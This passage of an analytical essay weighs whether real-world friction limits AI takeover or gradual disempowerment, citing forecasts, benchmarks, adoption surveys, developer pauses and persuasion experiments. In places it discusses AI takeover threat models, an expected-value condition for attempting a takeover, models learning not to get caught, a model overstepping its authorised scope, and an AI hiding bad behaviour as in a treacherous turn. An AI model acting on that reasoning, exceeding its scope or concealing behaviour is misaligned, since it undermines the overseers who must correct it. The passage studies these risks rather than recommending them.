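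He discusses most of the real-world limits under premise 5, where he says that getting from seeking power to having it is far from trivial. An AI might need chips from factories that cost billions of dollars, and experiments that take time. Large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. Its opponents would have AI systems too, including some they could trust. After a serious incident, governments might ban products or sign treaties. As an example of how strongly people can react, he cites the decline of nuclear power in some countries after well-known accidents.

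He doubts that such reactions would always be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the planet is still warming. A company that sees its AI misbehave might also train it in a way that teaches it not to get caught. Cautious companies might lose ground to reckless ones.

Carlsmith treats friction much more fully than the fearful inference does, but he lists the obstacles without measuring them. He doesn't estimate how long an AI would take to get its chips, or how often people would catch it trying. His single probability for premise 5 has to cover all of this. Since the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, a reader who thinks friction makes premise 5 half as likely as Carlsmith does should halve the total. A reader who thinks friction makes the premise almost certainly false can dismiss the argument, but has to defend that claim about friction.

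### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental AI progress could slowly remove human influence over the main systems of society through existing trends and incentives, without an attack by an AI or any single transformative advance.

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI because its competitors have done so. Other firms do the same, and wages fall as a share of national income. The government then gets less of its revenue from taxing workers and more from taxing the companies that own the AI, so it gives those companies more attention. Voters who object get most of their news and advice from AI systems. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and none requires an AI to outwit anyone.

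Slow adoption does little to refute the argument that people could lose influence to AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will unfold over decades, that loss may take decades too. Some frictions even make the danger worse. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing the loss would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research. Disagreement among governments, which hinders the use of AI to solve climate change, would also hinder these efforts.

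*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to this and similar scenarios, pointing out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are losing power. This is a gap in the argument because AI needs customers, electricity and political permission, and a country with mass unemployment might withhold all three. A recession could also cut the investment that pays for better systems. The scenario works only if people become weak enough to lose control without becoming angry or poor enough to disrupt the technology.

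The argument also has to explain why the loss would be permanent. Groups without political power have gained it before, as workers and women did when they won the vote. But workers could strike and armies needed soldiers, and AI might take away that kind of leverage. How much leverage people would keep depends on how completely AI can replace them, so the argument still has to address how much real-world friction limits AI, even if the change is gradual.

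### Whether intelligence brings power

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual case for existential risk from AI. Katja Grace doubts that being cleverer than any person would give AI as much power as people assume, though she doesn't deny that AI may become that clever.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and organisation, not to individual brains. So an AI twice as clever as anyone alive wouldn't produce technology twice as good, because one person's contribution to technology is tiny. Even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

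This is a good objection to stories about a single machine. It is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, in which the AIs would form a society of their own, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She adds that the outcome depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own aims. AIs that amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably can't take over the world, AIs that amount to a million human civilisations probably can, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies fall in between.

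Her points about trust and ownership apply more directly to his argument. AI systems don't normally collect wages, own property or vote, so the proceeds of their work go to their owners. People who can't tell what goals an AI has have a reason to prefer a slightly worse system that they understand. People create these frictions deliberately, and they would slow an AI that tried to gain power by ordinary economic means. They do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which the AI's owners may gain at everyone else's expense before losing control themselves.

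Grace also questions whether an AI would bother to take over. She says that taking over the universe might help her find a good romance, but would take an absurd amount of resources. Suppose an AI can achieve a fraction c of its aims by working peacefully, all of them by a successful takeover, and none by a failed one. Attempting a takeover is better on average only if the chance of success is greater than c. If peaceful work gives the AI 90% of what it wants, it needs a better than 90% chance. If peaceful work gives it 1%, a 2% chance is enough. Friction can therefore deter an AI from attempting a takeover, as well as defeat an attempt, but only if the AI could achieve some of its aims peacefully.

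Grace's neatest argument replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the case for doom. Corporations pursue goals that differ from society's, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, yet people mostly keep them under control. She allows that corporations may be safer because they consist of humans, but says the case for doom then has to include this difference. Carlsmith had included it the year before, noting that human abilities limit corporations and human values partly guide them. The parallel therefore defeats the argument from superior ability alone, but not his version. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

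### Fast, concentrated, or neither

Vinding objects that people who hear that AI will dominate the future tend to picture only one outcome, a single machine with total power. The claim could also describe AIs that hold most of the seats in an elected government, or people who gradually replace parts of their brains with implants. AI could take decades or even centuries to become dominant. Even if it develops fast, the growth might be spread across an economy of machines, as Hanson argued against Yudkowsky, rather than concentrated in one system. Vinding considers distributed growth much more likely.

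Kulveit's group and Carlsmith can agree with nearly all of this, since their arguments work even if change is slow and there are many AIs. It is more of a problem for Karnofsky, because his comparison of total numbers matters only if the AIs form a single side. AIs that belong to rival companies and do different jobs might not. They could still form an alliance, but a defender of his argument has to explain how.

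How quickly AI gains power and how concentrated that power is also affect what people should do. If one system is going to take over within days, nearly everything depends on how its makers design it. If many systems gain influence over fifty years, laws, institutions and public attitudes have time to influence the outcome, and people can correct mistakes. Vinding argues that a slow change could fix the wrong values in place just as permanently as a fast one, and that efforts to prevent this may be more likely to succeed when change is slow. This is his reply to the view that fast scenarios deserve priority because more is at stake in them.

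He concedes that his conceptual points probably don't contradict anyone's stated view, and he is right that they concern what follows from what. His belief that sudden change is unlikely is a forecast based partly on trends in computer hardware and economic growth as he read them in 2022, so newer evidence could overturn it.

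## Evidence on science and engineering

Vinding was reading trends as they stood in 2022, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how AI was speeding up the company's own work, its model Claude Opus 3 succeeded about half the time in March 2024 on software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same success rate on tasks that take people 12 hours. The best systems of October 2026 also solve research problems in mathematics and run machine-learning experiments without help.

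That is far short of a maximal AI, but it is enough to start testing how far reasoning can replace experiments, materials and waiting.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no materials and don't have to wait for anything to grow, so friction should matter less in mathematics than in any other field. FrontierMath is a private set of very hard problems kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Models may search the web and run code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%, so Tier 4 can no longer measure further improvement in the best models.

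Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems in June, so the last score isn't strictly comparable with the others. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. There is little sign that this helped, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen.

Unlike benchmark problems, research problems don't have known answers. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. That summer it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and said each advance resolved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its normal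 prices. The programmer Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 for each problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent the money on without solving them.

Either price is tiny, but a proof must also be written up and checked. OpenAI attempted another set of research problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For the ten results, people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised them, translating them into a language in which a computer can check every step. This removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is correct, provided the formal statement matches the original problem.

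It doesn't show whether the idea is new. Scientific American reports that experts spent days on the nearly 250-page paper and concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI had initially said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

Checking has since become a bigger job. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many come with formal proofs, but OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. If an expert needed a week for each manuscript, checking them all would take nearly 14 years of expert time. Hundreds of experts could share the work, but they would have to put their own research aside. Willison quotes the eminent mathematician Terence Tao, who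 fears that people will stop sharing promising ideas because even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first.

Mathematics is still good evidence for the defenders. Kelly asked why the limit on intelligence shouldn't lie at the human level or just above it, and for mathematical reasoning a limit that close now looks unlikely. It is harder to extend this conclusion to other fields. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that the advances could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, and perhaps they will. But engineers designed aircraft for a century without a solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They used approximations and wind tunnels, and a proof wouldn't replace the wind tunnel tests.

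### Speeding up AI research

AI researchers need to run experiments on expensive chips. But the work happens entirely on computers, so an AI can run the experiments itself and often get results quickly.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. According to a footnote, the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up.

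The 52 therefore describes a small program after Claude had rewritten it, not the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. Anthropic discusses that pace in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI.

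Both sets of figures are self-reported. A company has an obvious reason to publicise a 52-fold gain and may be less willing to announce that it has crossed one of its own danger thresholds. Outsiders can check a little of this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February claims about automated research and saw a confidential document with some results of the company's internal monitoring. Nearly everyone else has to rely on what Anthropic publishes.

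The two findings can both be true, because a huge gain in one kind of work may add little to the total. METR (2026) modelled this for a researcher who divides her time between coding and everything else. Let β be the share of her time that coding took before AI, and g the number of times faster AI makes the coding. If she divides her time as well as possible, her output rises by a factor of

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

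The remaining symbol, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At 0 it can't do so at all. At high values it can do so easily, for instance because she can run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Suppose that coding used to take half her time. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes g^β.)

| σ | Output if coding is 10 times as fast | Output if coding takes no time |
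|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 times | No limit |

The harmonic mean used earlier corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Sceptics who predict a low ceiling are in effect assuming that σ is below 1, and defenders who see no ceiling are assuming it is at least 1. METR didn't know the right value for AI research, so it tried a range.

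Anthropic's experience fits the upper rows of the table, at least for now. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas and projects than they could pursue. Similarly, in computer security, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and fixing them became the slow part. These bottlenecks may not last, since Anthropic now has Claude review code too. By the company's retrospective analysis, those reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

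### Whether the gains build on themselves

Even a large speed-up needn't lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any additional researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

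1. The return to research, or how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

An algorithm improves, in this sense, when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the first number about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the third number at about 6.5 on that scale. The second must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

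They have almost no direct evidence of the actual figure, but they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a survey of Anthropic staff in 2026, the typical answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much. If that is right, each point on the index was worth

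4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% more productivity. This is below the threshold, and both Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

The result quantifies the growth assumption in Good's argument. With these values, a 10-point gain on the index leads to a further gain of about 5.6 points, then 3.2, and so on, for a total of about 23. This matches the series of shrinking redesigns described earlier, with r at about 0.56. Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration look right for the period the estimate covers.

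But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably added more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that researchers find the help increasingly valuable.

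Other limits could weaken the loop. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs, so a shortage of chips may delay the testing of better ideas. Some improvements also run out. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress.

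An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at other useful work. Good's definition doesn't allow for this, because it describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at everything. If AI develops this unevenly, an excellent score in mathematics will be a poor guide to what it can do in a hospital.

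### Research without a fixed target

The difference between the two kinds of task shows up in experiments on AI research. In one that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

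Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a numerical target. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, and the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded it.

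The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas failed. One agent tried six approaches to building a detector and abandoned them all within fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, though it had 110 hours left. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

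The team got similar results when it repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The new agent made better use of real-world data, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificially altered data. But the new agent spent nearly all its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

This is the best evidence so far for the sceptics on AI research, because the agents had plenty of time and money and still got stuck, but it consists of only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, and the team includes Narayanan and Kapoor. They published the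 reviews so that others can check their reading, and several co-authors interpret the failures differently.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how things had turned out, judged the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But these were moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in five, a model with those two rates would have the better idea at about 29% of decisions:

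0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.288.

How much this matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the whole field come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that. If Anthropic is right, agents could greatly speed up AI research even if they can't write a good paper on an open question. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress.

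### Laboratory science

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work when they have no experience of it. They assigned 153 participants to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

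Those percentages amount to about four people with AI and five without it. The trial supports the sceptics, since it gives no sign that good advice turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as without it, the difference could still have been due to chance. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who already have the manual skills and might get more from an AI's ideas.

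In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the discovery is a poor example of reasoning replacing experiments, because Claude was reasoning from years of them. It could still show that reasoning can get more out of experiments people have already done. Amodei's example of CRISPR, which biologists took 25 years to exploit, relies on the same possibility. Measuring Claude's contribution would require knowing what the group had worked out before Claude became involved.

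Drugs provide a longer test, because a company can use AI to design a molecule but still has to try it on patients. One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the drug itself. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo.

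This result is encouraging for the defenders because a drug that AI designed for a target that AI chose appears to help patients. But each group had only about 18 patients and the trial mainly tested safety, so the drug needs larger trials to show whether it works.

The timing is better evidence for the sceptics. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming the compound as its candidate in early 2021. The trial results came out more than four years later. Even if the AI had designed the drug instantly, the company would have had those results only about a third faster. As in the imaginary drug programme earlier, the larger savings would have to come from shorter trials or fewer failures. One success is not enough to tell whether AI reduces failures. Researchers need to compare the approval rates of AI-designed drugs and other drugs, and it takes many years for enough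 of them to be approved or fail.

### Evidence about more capable systems

Researchers can test only existing AI systems, and the results go out of date quickly. The models in Hong's trial were already well behind the best ones when the results appeared. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. A failure in either study is weak evidence about systems a few years from now, as is any bottleneck that a better model might remove.

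Other delays, such as the 12 weeks of the rentosertib trial, don't depend on the model. Anthropic, which expects AI to become far more capable, makes the same point about learning a drug's effects over decades of use. Nobody knows how many such trials a much better designer would need, or how often it could find a quicker test that regulators would trust.

Researchers could begin to test this by giving successive models the same laboratory problem and equipment, and counting the experiments each needs to solve it. A fall from 12 to 6 to 3 would make Amodei's forecast of several decades of medical progress in a single decade look more plausible, while a fall from 12 to 11 to 10.5 would make Kelly's objection look stronger. The trend might change with a model far more capable than any in the study, but the study would measure the returns to intelligence in a laboratory, which scores in mathematics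 and programming can't do.

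## Evidence on firms, markets and politics

Companies, markets and governments can slow AI, just as laboratory experiments can, but unlike a cell culture they can move faster when they have a reason to. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that they sometimes slowed AI and sometimes sped up.

### Inside a software company

The most detailed evidence comes from software developers, who took up AI early and whose tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before it goes into the main version.

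The company put no limit on how much its staff could use AI tools, and its records covered 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in co-workers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods estimated average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

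The gain grew with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled nine months later. The gain also depended on the code's age. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but in older ones the rise was 12%, which could be due to chance.

Review then became the bottleneck. By April 2026 developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Rather than let changes wait for a person to read them, the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People were still reviewing more than twice as many changes as before (3.1 × 68/89 ≈ 2.4), but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

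This company's managers were mostly able to relax human review because it was a habit rather than a fixed limit on how fast the company could change its software. It is harder to tell whether they were wise to do so. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, but security flaws and code that nobody quite understands may go unnoticed for years. A company that sells customer-support software can also take risks that a hospital or an airline can't.

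People seem to be reviewing less code elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular public projects. Maintainers may have read some of these without commenting.

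### From code to products

A pull request is only one step towards a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, from writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Coding activity, measured by the number of batches of changes that developers saved, rose by as much as 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

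Those figures slightly overstate the gap, because the 180% includes the effect of agents that work on a task unsupervised. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains that the researchers didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Without the agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still more than four times the rise in releases.

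Demirer and colleagues think that the later, human stages of the work hold back the gains from the earlier ones. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This plays the same role as σ in METR's formula, where any value below 1 implies a ceiling. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, a σ of 0.25 would limit her output to

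0.5^(1/(0.25 − 1)) ≈ 2.5 times

what it was before. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide, but it favours the sceptics' view of software development as it stood in early 2026.

But an estimate of σ applies to a particular way of working. When the company that He and colleagues studied let AI review code, the ceiling set by human reviewers became less relevant. Companies can also hand testing and release to AI if they are willing to trust the results.

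Finished software also needs users. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data don't show which. People also have limited time for apps, and cheaper code doesn't give them more. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss large benefits there.

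### Profits

Large companies are using AI more, but many can't yet see the effect in their profits. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was almost the same as a year earlier.

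Profit is a poor measure of whether AI saves work. Suppose every removal firm in a city uses AI to cut its costs by £50 a job, and competition then forces them all to cut their prices by £50. Their customers get the whole saving and profits don't change. Profits may also stay flat because staff gain less from AI than people think, or because they spend the time they save on work that brings in no money.

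Surveys that ask about productivity have found little effect so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, a welcome gain but far too small to transform the economy. However, for most of the past three years, agents could not yet do hours of work unsupervised. The executives also used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week themselves, so they may not be good judges of what the newest systems can do for their staff.

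### Counting the users

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, but only a minority of American firms report using AI. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, conducted every two weeks, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that it had reached 24.6% by early October.

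These figures measure different things. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, about 15% of the world's population, live all over the world and include people who want help with homework or a recipe. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks, and it counts a family bakery and a supermarket chain as one firm each. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) points out that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees and together employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

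If a town has 99 firms of five people each and one firm of 500, and only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms have adopted it but about half of workers have an employer that uses it. Large firms are also well ahead in practice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted survey figures that the Census Bureau published in October, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

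Four American figures from around the end of 2025 show how much the choice of measure matters:

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, from the Census survey | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Firms that use AI, from a survey of executives, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

Allen thinks the widest gap, between 18% and 78%, comes mainly from differences in what the surveys count. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employee-weighted figure of 32%, which suggests that weighting by employees closes less than a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest probably depends on how the questions are worded and who answers them. An executive may count minor uses that someone filling in a Census form would leave out, or may want the firm to look modern.

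Survey estimates of AI use among small businesses vary just as widely. TechRadar's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth* reports that 46% of respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey were using AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) gives a figure of 86%, but the respondents were all graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

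The Census survey is better for measuring change, because the Bureau has asked the same question since November 2025. Before that it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded a lot of office work. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the older question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. Adoption has risen a good deal since, so a few flat months were a poor predictor of later adoption.

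The newer figures don't show how long adoption will take either. Between early November 2025 and early October 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. It will reach 90% in about eight years if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points a year, or in a little over three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and nobody can tell from eleven months of data which stage these firms are in.

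Regulation doesn't seem to have kept AI out of health care. The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same period, moving from slightly above the national average to three points above it. But the sector includes dentists and nurseries as well as hospitals, and a practice counts as a user even if it uses AI only for billing, so the figures don't measure whether doctors let AI make diagnoses.

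They also don't show how much a firm relies on AI. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer parts of their business. Allen reports that only 12% of workers used generative AI for work every day in the week before a November 2025 survey.

Above all, the firms in these surveys were deciding whether to use today's AI, which needs instructions, makes mistakes and has to be checked. We can't infer from their choices how quickly they would adopt a system that could do a whole job unsupervised. Such a system might spread much faster, because a manager could assign it work as she would an experienced new colleague, without redesigning the office around it. But it might also meet more resistance from the staff it threatened to replace.

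Three new models came out during the software company study, so he and colleagues tried to find out whether better models or more practice had raised developers' output. They couldn't separate the two, because each model arrived just as developers were using AI more heavily. When they tested an imaginary release in a month without one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

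### Electricity, chips and pauses

AI companies also need electricity and equipment from suppliers who can't always provide them and don't always want to. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres. Officials can reverse that decision, so by itself it only delays companies, which can meanwhile build elsewhere or generate their own power. But where a grid is short of capacity, somebody has to build power lines and power stations even after the pause is lifted, and that usually takes years.

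The shortage of memory chips is also a delay in one sense, since high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories and no law of nature prevents them. But a delay that keeps recurring can limit growth for a long time. Suppose that demand for memory doubles every year and a factory takes three years to build. If a manufacturer orders only enough capacity to meet today's demand, demand will be eight times as large when the factory opens. To keep up, manufacturers have to build for demand that doesn't exist yet, and they will lose a lot of money if it never appears.

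AI might shorten these delays by designing chips that need less memory or by finding spare capacity on the grid. It could also lengthen them, because people will want more electricity and memory for AI as it becomes more useful. Which effect is larger depends on how fast efficiency improves compared with demand, and a shortage or a pause in approvals isn't enough evidence to settle that.

OpenAI paused training for a different reason. In August 2026 the company announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which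 hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The August pause was a delay. The September pause could last longer, because it depended on a condition instead of a date. Both count against the idea that a company in a race will never stop. However, OpenAI imposed these limits on itself and can lift them, and it has a reason to do so if its rivals catch up. It may also still be able to use a model internally after shelving its release.

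In these cases, greater capability increased friction. Developers have few reasons to stop training a model that can do very little, but a strong reason to stop if it can act on its own and oversteps its limits. Anyone who expects friction to shrink steadily as AI improves has to account for this. But developers would have this reason to pause only if they noticed the problem, which they might not if the AI hid its bad behaviour, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

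### Talking people round

Much political friction comes from people who can refuse, so an AI that could change their minds would face less of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI's ability to persuade in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

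The AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than people who had done well in a persuasion tournament. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. After the researchers coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

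Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims appeared to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

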